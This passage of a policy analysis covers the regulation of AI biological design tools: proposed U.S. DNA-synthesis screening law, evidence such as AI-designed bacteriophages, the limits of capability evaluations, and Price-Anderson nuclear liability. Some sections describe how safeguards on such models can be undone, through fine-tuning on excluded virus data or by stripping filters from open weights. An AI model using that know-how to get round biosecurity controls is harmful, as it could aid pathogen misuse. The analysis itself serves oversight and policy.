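The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would cover private buyers as well. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it as S. 3741 in January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment to people in the United States. Suppliers would have to check orders against an official list of worrying sequences and verify customers' identity and legitimacy. They would also share limited information about suspicious orders through a central system, since one company cannot see what a customer has bought from another.

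| | White House policy | Senate bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Those with federal life sciences funding | All buyers in the United States |
| Checks on suppliers | NIST verifies screening systems and tests suppliers | Audits and tests at random intervals |
| Records of orders | Kept for at least eight years | No express general requirement |
| Main penalties | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations |
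| Status in November 2026 | Issued, with full effect from October 2027 | Not passed |

The bill also tries to limit the burden on science. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years. The bill notably omits a general duty to keep records, which Baker and Church made the basis of their whole proposal.

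Support for compulsory screening is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of it, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies' signatures are more telling than those of the AI companies, which gave up little by signing because other businesses would carry the duty.

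GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* urged Congress to act in its current session. By 12 November, Congress had passed neither S. 3741 nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197. NTI now wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would probably have to start again.

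Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that an American law could lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, even without a treaty. A supplier with no American customers would have little commercial reason to follow the rules. Hopkins also warns about deadlock in Congress and the risk that the industry will gain too much influence over its regulator.

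In August 2026 British ministers were considering legislation of their own. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that one option was to amend existing laws to require laboratories making synthetic DNA to verify that customers were legitimate and report worrying requests to the authorities. Britain's 2024 guidance imposes no such duty. Acting alone would have a limited effect, because customers refused by a British supplier could try one abroad. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the Cabinet Office's October announcement of the lab, did not include a screening requirement.

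### Combining the measures with binding rules

A government can adopt all these measures and still regulate the riskiest tools. Bloomfield and colleagues support both compulsory screening and compulsory evaluation. The Senate bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government prepares a wider biosecurity strategy, and it would have the White House science office look for gaps in existing powers and recommend new powers. That review could consider a duty to evaluate design tools, although the bill does not mention one.

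The measures could support one another. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on unpublished data about human viruses. Regular monitoring has already identified models of this type as a concern, so the law requires an evaluation before release. Because of the result, the laboratory offers the model through managed access instead of publishing its weights. Each design carries a signed record, which a DNA supplier checks along with the customer's identity. The supplier could still refuse a dangerous order if the weights leaked, and even if someone got around the supplier, the limits on access would have kept the model from most people who might misuse it.

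However, several layers of safeguards offer less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If two safeguards each missed one attack in ten, together they would miss one in a hundred only if their failures were unrelated. But if managed access failed, an attacker could use a powerful design tool to produce sequences that screening systems do not recognise, so screening would be more likely to fail too.

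The measures also differ in how easily a government can correct a mistake. It can tighten screening rules next year for all later orders or replace weak voluntary guidance with a statute, but it cannot withdraw a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for the hundreds of low-risk tools than for a high-concern model whose developer is about to publish the weights.

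## How mature the threat is

Nobody has publicly shown that a biological design tool can produce a pathogen more dangerous to people than those found in nature. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found no known case of anyone using such a tool to cause harm. Opponents of binding rules say that a law passed on this evidence would burden research to prevent a hypothetical danger. But the tools are improving quickly. In March 2025 an expert committee said that no tool could design a new virus, and by September researchers had used two tools to design working viruses, although these infect only bacteria.

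### The sceptical evidence

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research on two threat models, meaning accounts of how a harm would come about. In one, a language model helps someone plan a biological attack. In the other, a biological design tool helps someone create a new toxin or a more dangerous pathogen. The reviewers work at universities, a research institute and AI companies including Cohere and Mistral.

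Four studies of language models tested planning, not laboratory work. The smallest involved at most 12 students and had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show what the models added. Studies by RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, made that comparison and found no statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge the result. All four studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

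Peppin and colleagues judged the threat from design tools mainly by how well the tools did ordinary science. Several studies had found that AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes were less useful for finding drugs than laboratory measurements. If a tool struggles with tasks that scientists understand well, it is probably unreliable at designing something harmful. This inference is sensible but limited, because a drug has to be safe as well as effective, and a toxin doesn't have to be safe.

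They also stress how much skill and equipment an attacker would need. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials, though that is still a large number of people to rely on not to attack. The paper's own table rates the barriers to making or altering a pathogen as "medium" in three cases out of four.

Biological data are expensive to produce, and companies keep much of them private. Peppin and colleagues therefore expect design tools to improve more slowly and less predictably than other kinds of AI. Slow progress would be a reason to wait before legislating, but if progress is also unpredictable, a government that waits may not get the warning it needs.

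They concluded that biological harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but that dismissing it would be irresponsible. They wanted governments to improve threat models and tests before requiring developers to run tests of doubtful validity. They also recommended paying more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a whole. American state laws on frontier AI pay more attention to general-purpose models.

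### What the National Academies concluded

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is more useful to a legislator because it separates easy design tasks from hard ones. Its committee considered three ways in which someone might misuse a design tool:

1. **Designing a single molecule, such as a toxin.** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local and would not cause an epidemic.
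2. **Altering an existing pathogen to cause worse disease.** Tools might predict some specific features related to this, but poor data and the complexity of the biology limited what they could do.
3. **Designing a new virus.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one. It thought that this ability, if it ever arrived, would add the most to the risk of a pandemic.

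The main obstacle to the second and third tasks was a lack of data. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures, which laboratories collected over decades. Researchers have far more virus sequences, including over 15 million genomes of the virus that causes Covid-19, but they have measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them, according to the National Academies. A model cannot learn how a sequence relates to a trait that nobody has measured. Traits such as how easily a virus spreads are especially difficult because they depend on many interactions between the virus and its host.

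The committee also concluded that better designs would still have to be made and tested. AI helped mostly with generating ideas and choosing among designs. Automated laboratories might later ease the physical work as well.

These were expert judgements about capability, because the committee found a "distinct lack" of studies measuring the biosecurity risk of design tools. That gap weakens confident claims of safety and danger equally.

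### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect only bacteria. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute posted a paper describing 16 working phages whose whole genomes AI models had designed. *Science News* covered the work at the time in "AI generated its first working genome". After peer review, *Science* published the paper on 6 August 2026 as "Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models", by King, Driscoll and colleagues.

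The models, Evo and Evo 2, generated thousands of candidate genomes, and the researchers tested 285 of them, according to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*. Sixteen produced viable viruses, a success rate of 5.6%. A mixture of the new phages killed strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural phage the designs were modelled on. One of the 16 differed so much from its natural relatives that it would count as a new species under some definitions.

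The medical value is clear because doctors in some countries already use phages against infections that antibiotics cannot cure, and it would be harder for bacteria to develop resistance to several different phages at once. Brian Hie, who led the work, made this point in a statement quoted in Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*.

The result reveals much less about viruses that infect people. The researchers chose a small, well-studied phage and harmless laboratory bacteria. Half of the working phages had also picked up mutations, which suggests that natural evolution helped finish the designs, according to Simon Jackson of Waikato University in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. Above all, the experiment counted a phage as a success if it multiplied in bacteria, and did not test whether a model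 can design a virus that causes human disease or passes from person to person, the traits the National Academies committee considered hardest to predict.

Specialists disagree about how much the low success rate reduces the risk. Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University told the Science Media Centre that the risk was lower than with ordinary language models, because someone must test each genome in a laboratory and most will fail. He doubts that efficiency will improve sharply, because the data are limited. Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester called the work an important milestone and named larger, more complex genomes as the next challenge. One success in 18 is already useful for harmless phages, but the same rate would be a greater obstacle with a dangerous human virus, because every test would need specialised containment and trained staff.

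The study makes the committee's third finding partly out of date. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, announced the National Academies report in March, only six months before the phage paper appeared. Anyone who took the finding to mean that AI could not produce the genome of any working virus would have been wrong within the year, although one could argue that the phages were not designed from nothing, since the researchers used a natural virus as a template. The committee's conclusion about viruses that could cause a human epidemic still stands.

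*Science* also published a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University. They wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists and "the governance to safely steer it does not", according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They want researchers to keep sensitive viral sequences out of training data and not to use AI to compose the genomes of pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants. Fatemeh Vafaee of the University of New South Wales described stronger oversight as a precaution rather than a response to an immediate threat, according to Outlook India's *What We Know About AI-Created Viruses Never Seen In Nature*, and the evidence seems to support her view.

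### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. When they checked whether the exclusion had worked, the model performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*. On some tasks it did no better than chance, and when testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were "effectively random", ScienceBlog reports.

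Both sides can use this result. It shows that developers can voluntarily adopt a safeguard that has a large effect without making the model useless for other biology. It also fits the National Academies committee's view that a tool's abilities depend heavily on its data. However, the poor performance results from the developers' choice, not a natural limit of the technology, so it doesn't show how a similar model would perform if another developer left the data in.

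Inglesby and Hanke wrote in *Science* that further training could also partly undo the safeguard, but that nobody knows how easily or how completely. This matters because Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) state in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they have published the model's parameters, code and training data.

### Tool rankings and AI agents

The phage study is strong evidence about harmless viruses, but the evidence about dangerous ones, from the Global Risk Index, is weaker. According to RAND, several of the 13 tools rated "Red" in the index have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. This function corresponds to the second of the committee's three tasks, altering an existing pathogen.

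The index covers only leading tools, so it does not show how common dangerous ones are. A "Red" rating also does not show that anyone has used the tool to make something harmful. The National Academies committee noted that scientists can already predict some traits of pathogens without AI. The index rates what tools can do, so it does not measure how much they add to those methods. RAND's planned observatory should at least keep the ratings current. It will search for new tools automatically, give governments early warnings and let developers estimate the risk of their own models.

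Language-model agents could matter more than any single tool if they let less skilled people use all of them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that most agents could not run a protein model correctly every time. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude had successfully designed protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Protein binders are common in medical research. The two results come from different models and tasks, so they do not show a trend, and the second is a company's account of its own product. Neither result involved a pathogen or tested whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work that follows.

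Some uses of agents raise little concern. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on tools that help design or modify biological material and largely sets aside tools for harmless classification or quality control. A law could make the same distinction. Without that distinction, every laboratory that connected a chatbot to its sequence-sorting software might have to determine whether it had created a regulated product.

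### Whether small improvements add up

Much of the dispute concerns the steps between a design and an attack. Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study all of these steps, since a tool that helps with one may make little difference if the others remain hard. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, reply that a tool can raise the risk without being decisive at any one step. They judged that ESM3 could plausibly ease four of seven steps, though they call these judgements subjective.

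A calculation with invented numbers shows what each side gets right. Suppose an attack has seven steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that all seven succeed is 0.5^7, or about 1 in 128. If a tool raises the chance to 60% at four of the steps, the overall chance roughly doubles to 0.6^4 × 0.5^3, or about 1 in 62, even though no step has become easy.

Now suppose that one step the tool does not help with, such as part of the physical work, has only a 1% chance of success. The tool then raises the overall chance from about 1 in 6,400 to about 1 in 3,100. The risk still doubles, but the absolute increase is only a fiftieth of what it was in the first case. Qureshi and colleagues are therefore right that small improvements multiply, and Peppin and colleagues are right that a severe bottleneck keeps the total low. If automated laboratories removed the bottleneck, the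 same tool would become much more dangerous.

The calculation also helps with the case for regulation, because legislators must weigh the absolute increase in risk against the cost of a law. Nobody has measured that increase. Qureshi and colleagues did not estimate any probabilities, and the National Academies committee said it was not carrying out a formal risk assessment.

### Acting early or late

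If lawmakers act too early, they may make harmless projects slower and more expensive, and they may choose the wrong tools or tests. If they wait too long, the law cannot control model weights that are already public. Evo's weights, for example, were public by August 2024, at least a year before its developers reported that the model could help design working phages. If that capability had been dangerous, a law passed in response could have covered only later models.

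Uncertainty alone does not settle which mistake is worse, but a narrow evaluation law needs much less evidence to justify it than a broad one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a broad law would cost researchers $20 million a year. It would be worth having if it cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 1 in 50,000, since $1 trillion divided by 50,000 is $20 million. Experts cannot say whether the true reduction would be ten times larger or ten times smaller than that. A law that covered only a few tools and cost $2 million a year would need to cut the chance by only 1 in 500,000.

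Legislators can repeal a bad law but cannot recall a published model. This favours acting early, though less than it first appears, because a law's effects can also be hard to reverse. A cancelled research project may never restart, patients may wait longer for a vaccine, and agencies rarely give up powers.

US federal policy currently mainly restricts physical work. A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk life sciences research covers projects that plan to create or modify certain dangerous agents, including agents first designed on a computer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as building a design tool, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" such as a country of concern. The service, which advises Congress, lists three broad options for legislators: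 leave the matter to the executive branch, turn existing policies into law, or write new rules.

New legislation could impose duties immediately or only when a defined event occurs. The National Academies committee recommended a version of the second approach, which it called an "if-then" strategy. Officials would track data and capabilities, and crossing a threshold would lead to a risk assessment and safeguards. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) presents this as an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. A statute could use the committee's thresholds to trigger legal duties for developers, though the committee did not propose this.

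| | Duties now | Duties that start at a trigger | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden before anyone confirms a danger | Falls on every covered developer | Mostly the government's cost of monitoring | None |
| If a dangerous capability appears suddenly | Regulators may be able to stop the release | Depends on whether the trigger comes before release | Legislators must first pass a law |
| Main way it can fail | The law covers the wrong tools or requires poor tests | Officials miss the trigger or dispute it | The weights are public before the law takes effect |

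Waiting looks worse given how slowly Congress moves. By November 2026 it had not passed even the widely supported bill on DNA synthesis screening, and a bill on design tools would have less support.

A trigger avoids that delay but is hard to define. One of the committee's examples is a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself. The phage study produced new viruses that multiplied, but only one design in 18 worked, and lawyers could argue for years over whether that is predictable. The example also does not distinguish phages from viruses that infect people. A statute would have to specify the kind of virus and the success rate, and name an official who must decide within a fixed time.

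A trigger based on data would work better. The committee called the availability of good data the leading indicator of new abilities, and a developer must obtain the data before it can train a model or publish the weights. Congress could pass a law now that requires evaluation once a developer starts training on a large dataset linking human virus sequences to measured traits. Such a law would not affect most laboratories. In practice it would differ little from Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed data criterion, so supporters of a narrow law and supporters of a trigger disagree less than it may seem.

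### Findings that would change the balance

The most direct proof of danger would be a working human pathogen designed by AI. Making one would be reckless, and Inglesby and Hanke argue that researchers should not try. Legislators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, since no responsible scientist could supply the direct proof that some sceptics insist on.

Several safer findings ought to persuade sceptics that binding duties are due. One would be the appearance of a large, reliable dataset of the kind the National Academies committee said did not exist. Another would be independent confirmation that a design tool predicts a worrying trait much more accurately than older methods. A much higher success rate with larger phages would show, without putting anyone at risk, that whole-genome design was improving. For agents, the most informative evidence would be a controlled trial in which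 novices attempted harmless laboratory work, some with an agent and design tools and some without. If the first group did far better, the argument that the need for laboratory skill protects the public would be much weaker.

Supporters of immediate regulation should also be willing to change their minds. If a secure government evaluation found that models trained on data about human viruses still performed close to chance, Evo 2's weakness would look like a limit of the technology and not just the result of leaving data out. That finding would weaken the case for a duty that starts immediately. So would several years of stalled progress in genome design, or a study of the whole chain that found physical work remained a severe bottleneck even with automated laboratories. A data-based trigger might still be worth enacting, though, because it would impose so little burden while inactive.

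## Whether evaluations can detect the danger

A law requiring developers to evaluate their tools is of little use if the tests cannot tell dangerous tools from harmless ones. Researchers have proposed tests for biological design tools and tried some of them. The results published so far do not justify blocking a release on a test score alone, but they do support asking developers for more information.

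### What a test would measure

Evaluators can test a chatbot by giving it questions about laboratory work and comparing its score with what people achieve using a search engine. A protein model cannot take such a test, because its inputs and outputs are sequences or coordinates. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) says that evaluators will have to set computational tasks instead. For example, they could have a model predict which mutations would stop an enzyme from working, then compare its predictions with laboratory measurements.

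Evo 2's developers similarly used ProteinGym to check the effect of leaving out viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data. ProteinGym is a public benchmark that researchers normally use to see how well a model predicts the effects of mutations.

Evaluators also have to decide which abilities to look for. Pannu and Bloomfield, who also worked on the *Science* proposal, and their co-authors would test for capabilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens. A list of pathogens is easy to follow, but it leaves out any that nobody has made yet. They would start with capabilities that could help someone create a contagious agent able to cause a pandemic in people, or a similar outbreak in animals or plants. They would give toxins a lower priority because toxins do not spread from person to person. Ordinary laboratory safety focuses more on common accidents with limited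 effects.

Pannu and colleagues' priorities make sense for a law aimed at catastrophes, but most of the capabilities do not exist yet. Of the examples they listed, researchers had fully demonstrated only one, the design of viral variants that evade immunity, so most tools would pass the evaluations. They would welcome that result because it would give biosecurity specialists evidence they now lack.

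A high score can also be misleading. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, simple statistics such as sequence length are enough to solve some benchmark tasks. A model that does well on such a task may have learned very little biology. Evaluators can correct for this by running a simple statistical method on the same task and counting only the model's advantage over it. The comparison also shows how much the tool adds to what scientists could already do.

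According to the review, scores can also be too high when test questions resemble a model's training data. Evaluators cannot check for this unless they know what data the model was trained on, which is a good reason to make developers disclose it.

### Harmless substitutes for dangerous experiments

Tests of chatbots mostly check whether a model will give a novice information that experts already have. Halstead points out that a test of a design tool may need to establish whether it can produce dangerous information that nobody has. Confirming the answer could mean making and studying a new virus, which would create the danger the law was meant to prevent.

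Evaluators can instead use a proxy, a harmless task that requires a similar ability. The American standards agency NIST has published one of the few laboratory studies of this kind. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI tools to redesign safe proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones, then tested whether the new versions still worked. Versions with nearly the same predicted shape as the original did not necessarily keep its activity. The researchers concluded that current tools could not reliably produce proteins that both worked and escaped DNA screening software.

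This is mildly reassuring about the tools, but it makes them harder to evaluate. A test that stops at the predicted shape would count some useless designs as successes. Going further takes a lot of work, and Ikonomova and colleagues reported that checking the designs took significant time, skill and resources.

Some protein designers point out that finding a design that works takes extensive laboratory testing. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) agrees that this is true of current tools but expects better ones to need fewer attempts. Proxy tests could measure that change. If 2 in 100 designs for a harmless enzyme worked one year and 30 in 100 worked the next, regulators would know that laboratory testing had become much less of an obstacle.

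Testing a proxy can still lead a regulator to misjudge the danger itself. The Evo models helped design working phages, yet Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving proteins from viruses that infect humans. A regulator who used phage design as the proxy would have overestimated Evo 2's ability with human viruses. The same proxy could underestimate that ability in a model trained mainly on human viruses.

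The best response is to choose proxies that match a model's training data and check them against existing laboratory measurements of real pathogens. Evaluators could do this in a secure facility without new experiments on dangerous organisms. But such measurements are scarce, so evaluators may be unable to check the proxies for some capabilities.

Other researchers have tested a tool without a laboratory. *Benchmarking Biosafety in Generative Protein Design* describes a pilot evaluation of RFdiffusion, an earlier version of the protein design tool RFdiffusion3. The researchers sorted requests into benign, ambiguous and malicious, and scored the tool on four measures, including whether it refused and how plausible its designs were. RFdiffusion refused nothing, and its designs scored no lower on plausibility for malicious requests than for benign ones.

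The first result is unsurprising, because the tool has no mechanism for refusing. The second shows that RFdiffusion handles the requests alike, but not that any of the designs would work. The pilot mainly tested safeguards, whereas the NIST study tested capability. A statute should require evaluators to report safeguards and capability separately. Otherwise a dangerous model could pass because of a filter that users can remove once the weights are public.

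*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) found that current software for predicting whether a design is harmful does not reliably flag even known threats. This weakens the case for evaluators using such software in place of laboratory work.

Few other evaluations of the design tools themselves are public. The Global Risk Index is a risk assessment, not a set of direct tests. Governments may have done unpublished work. In October 2024 President Biden directed the Defense Department to develop classified evaluations of AI models' ability to create or worsen biological threats, according to Pannu and colleagues.

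### Keeping the results out of the wrong hands

An evaluation can help someone cause harm. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, a post from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Smith, Rose and colleagues warn that a test may require a tool to complete a task involved in making a biological weapon, and the test's designer then has to write down how to do that task. Even a score alone could help an attacker by showing which of several free tools was the most capable.

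Researchers already handle this by withholding details. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of 107 tests for AI agents, publishes only two examples and keeps the full set under restricted access. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests how well language models use protein design tools, leaves out the pathogen, the properties the designs were meant to have and the scoring method. RAND plans to publish summaries from its observatory and give detailed assessments only to trusted governments. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test questions.

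But outside scientists cannot easily check a secret test, and a developer could fail one without learning why. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system for AI developers to share evaluations with one another and with governments. That would suit a few large companies better than hundreds of university laboratories, many of which have nobody cleared to see sensitive material. A regulator could publish its general method and the harmless proxies, and keep only the dangerous details secret. An independent panel with security clearance could hear appeals from developers.

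### What happens after a tool passes

An evaluation applies to the version tested, but users can change a model after its release. Scientists fine-tuned the first Evo model on human viruses within weeks of its release. CSIS compares omitting such viruses from Evo 2's training data to teaching chemistry from a textbook without the chapters on explosives. A student might later read the missing chapters, or learn enough chemistry to work out their contents.

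Requiring a new evaluation for every altered version would be a poor solution. Epoch AI found 58 models based on the ESM-2 family of protein models. If all 58 were harmless, a test that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models would produce about three false alarms from this family alone.

Evaluations would be better if they measured how easily a model can change as well as what it can already do. Before release, evaluators could train a copy further on harmless data and measure how quickly a related ability improved. The result would be only a proxy, but it would give some warning about the risks of open weights. Neither this test nor a duty to re-evaluate models fine-tuned on especially sensitive data would stop someone willing to break the law.

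Developers may also offer several versions at once. Qureshi and colleagues note that ESM3 comes in three sizes. Anyone can download the smallest, but users can reach the two larger ones only through a service that filters for safety. An evaluator who tested the largest version through that service would be measuring the filter along with the model. If the weights later leaked, the result would be weak evidence of what the model could do without the filter.

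Combining a design tool with a general-purpose agent creates a different problem, because the agent may improve long after the tool has passed its evaluation. *ABLE* suggests that leading language models can lower the barriers to protein design by finding information, identifying suitable tools and running them. Findings like this can go out of date within months as new agents appear.

The agent's developer is usually better able to deal with this than the laboratory that published the protein model. A company that runs its agent as a service can test it with the most worrying design tools, repeat the test after each major update, and block some uses. The laboratory cannot recall the weights it has published. Putting the duty on the agent's developer would leave a gap for open-weight agents, which users can connect to any tool.

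### Which tools to test

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has made the strongest case against relying on evaluations now. Smith and colleagues say that biological tools vary too much in their inputs, outputs and purposes for one test to suit them all. A test of whether a protein design tool could produce a new toxin would be useless for a genome assembly tool, which does not design proteins. Each test would need its own specialists, because using these tools well takes considerable skill.

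They also doubt that governments can pick out the riskiest tools. For chatbots, officials can look at a few leading companies or the largest training runs, but leading biological tools come from many kinds of developer, and some need relatively little computing power. Specialists also disagree about which step in making a biological weapon is the hardest. A poorly funded group might benefit most from a tool that reduces the resources needed to make a known pathogen, while a well-funded group might benefit most from a tool that helps design something new.

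Smith and colleagues would therefore consider direct tests only if their review of published research and expert opinion left real doubt about a high-risk type of tool. Specialists could then try to make a tool of that type produce harmful information, and their results might help others write automated tests for later models. Smith and colleagues think the added danger and expense of this testing are unlikely to be justified when published evidence is enough for a decision.

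These are good reasons not to test every tool, and not to choose which ones to test by compute alone, but they are weaker reasons not to test a type of tool that a review has already identified as dangerous. The centre has since helped RAND produce the Global Risk Index, and by the centre's own reasoning, some tools that the index rated as high concern may now deserve closer testing.

CSIS suggests that the federal testing centre CAISI select tools for testing based on their training compute and dataset size. This would limit the number of tests but could miss a small model trained on dangerous data. CSIS warns that CAISI's recent focus on commercial AI might also exclude tools from universities and non-profits. Rivera agrees that compute is a poor guide to risk and prefers thresholds based on capability, if robust tests exist.

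But regulators cannot use capability to decide which tools to test, so they would still have to select tools by their training data and intended function.

### Why an accurate test can give mostly false alarms

The choice of which tools to test also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose 5 tools in a hypothetical group of 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous tools but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 dangerous tools and 995 × 0.05, or about 50, harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 12 would be correct.

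Now suppose the law covers only 50 tools, chosen by training data and function, and that 4 of the 5 dangerous ones are among them. The same test produces 3.6 true alarms and 2.3 false ones, so most alarms are real. But nobody tests the fifth dangerous tool.

Regulators could instead test all 1,000 tools and give the flagged ones a second test. The last row of the table shows the results, assuming that the second test is as accurate as the first and that their mistakes are unrelated.

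| Approach | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Dangerous tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 1,000 tools | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% | 0.5 |
| Test a class of 50 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 61% | 1.4 |
| Test all 1,000, then retest those flagged | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% | 0.9 |

Retesting cuts false alarms about as much as narrowing the class does, and it misses fewer dangerous tools. But it requires more than 1,000 tests instead of 50. It would also work less well if both tests used the same faulty proxy, because the second would probably wrongly flag the same harmless tools as the first.

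How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. Fifty are tolerable if each means that an expert spends a day reading the developer's documents, but not if each stops a laboratory from releasing a vaccine design tool for six months. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before any restriction.

Nobody knows the real error rates of tests for design tools. Researchers could estimate the false-alarm rate by testing a few hundred tools that specialists agree are harmless. The rate of missed dangers is much harder to estimate because so few dangerous tools are available to test. If a test correctly flagged all five known examples, it might still be poor, since a test that catches only 55% of dangerous tools would flag all five about one time in 20 (0.55^5 is about 0.05).

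### What a statute could require now

Even without a perfect test, a statute could now require the developers of a defined class of tools to document what each tool does, how much compute they used, what data they trained it on, and any safety tests they ran. Developers could disclose sensitive details about their data to the regulator in confidence. This information would help officials choose suitable proxies and check whether a model's training data included the test questions.

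The regulator could use a few screening questions to decide who has to provide all this. Did the developer train or fine-tune the tool on data linking human viruses to measured traits? Is the tool meant to design or alter viruses, or to predict how mutations affect their spread? Will the developer publish the weights? A doctoral student with a model of enzyme stability could answer no to the first two questions and post her work the same day. A laboratory that answered yes to either would have to notify the regulator before release, so that experts could compare the tool with similar ones.

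RAND's planned risk calculator for developers would work similarly and also suggest voluntary safeguards. RAND does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate. Answers to a statute's screening questions should not count as one either, or developers sued for negligence might cite them as proof of reasonable care.

Rivera proposes requiring review for a narrowly defined category of computer-based pathogen research, once before the government funds the work and again before anyone releases the tool. The White House could add this requirement to its policy on high-risk life sciences research, which now leaves out most purely computational work. Covering privately funded developers would still require a statute.

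Failing a test should not automatically block a tool's release until researchers have validated the test for that type of tool. They would need to show that the test's proxy predicts results for real pathogens, using existing measurements where possible, and a second laboratory would need to get similar results. The regulator should also know how often the test flags harmless tools and have at least a cautious estimate of how often it misses dangerous ones. Without this evidence, a developer could reasonably ask an American court to overturn the block as arbitrary.

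Congress could still pass both parts in one law. The duties to document and disclose would take effect immediately. The power to block a release based on a test would take effect for each type of tool once NIST had approved a test for it, which might happen years earlier for protein design tools than for genome models. To keep this power from being postponed indefinitely, the law could require NIST to report every year on which tests it had approved and what was delaying the rest. Until a test was approved, officials who wanted to delay a release would have to rely on expert judgement about the particular tool, and the law would have to say how long they could delay it.

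## Whether nuclear liability law is a good model

People who want strict liability for AI often cite nuclear power, where the law makes a plant's operator pay for an accident even if nobody was careless. Nuclear law would be a reasonable model for a local accident with a known source, but it fits a pandemic badly. Investigators might never connect the outbreak to a tool, and the losses could be thousands of times larger than any fund developers could raise.

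### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to invest in nuclear power. It has amended the Act several times, and in 2024 extended it to the end of 2065. After an accident at a large commercial reactor, the money would come in four steps:

1. The site's private insurance pays the first $500 million. Every site must carry this much cover, which is the most that private insurers will sell.
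2. If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. An owner in Arizona would have to help pay for an accident in Georgia.
3. If a court finds that claims may exceed these two sums, each owner may owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. The industry owes nothing more. Congress then decides whether to provide further money, and the Act does not specify where it would come from.

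These amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, counts 95 reactors in the scheme, including one closed reactor in California that still takes part. The total is therefore:

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | | $0.50 billion |
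| Payments from all reactor owners | 95 × $158 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Most the industry would pay | | $16.26 billion |

Nearly all of this money would be collected only after an accident, which keeps the scheme cheap in normal years. The average annual premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million. After an accident, owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

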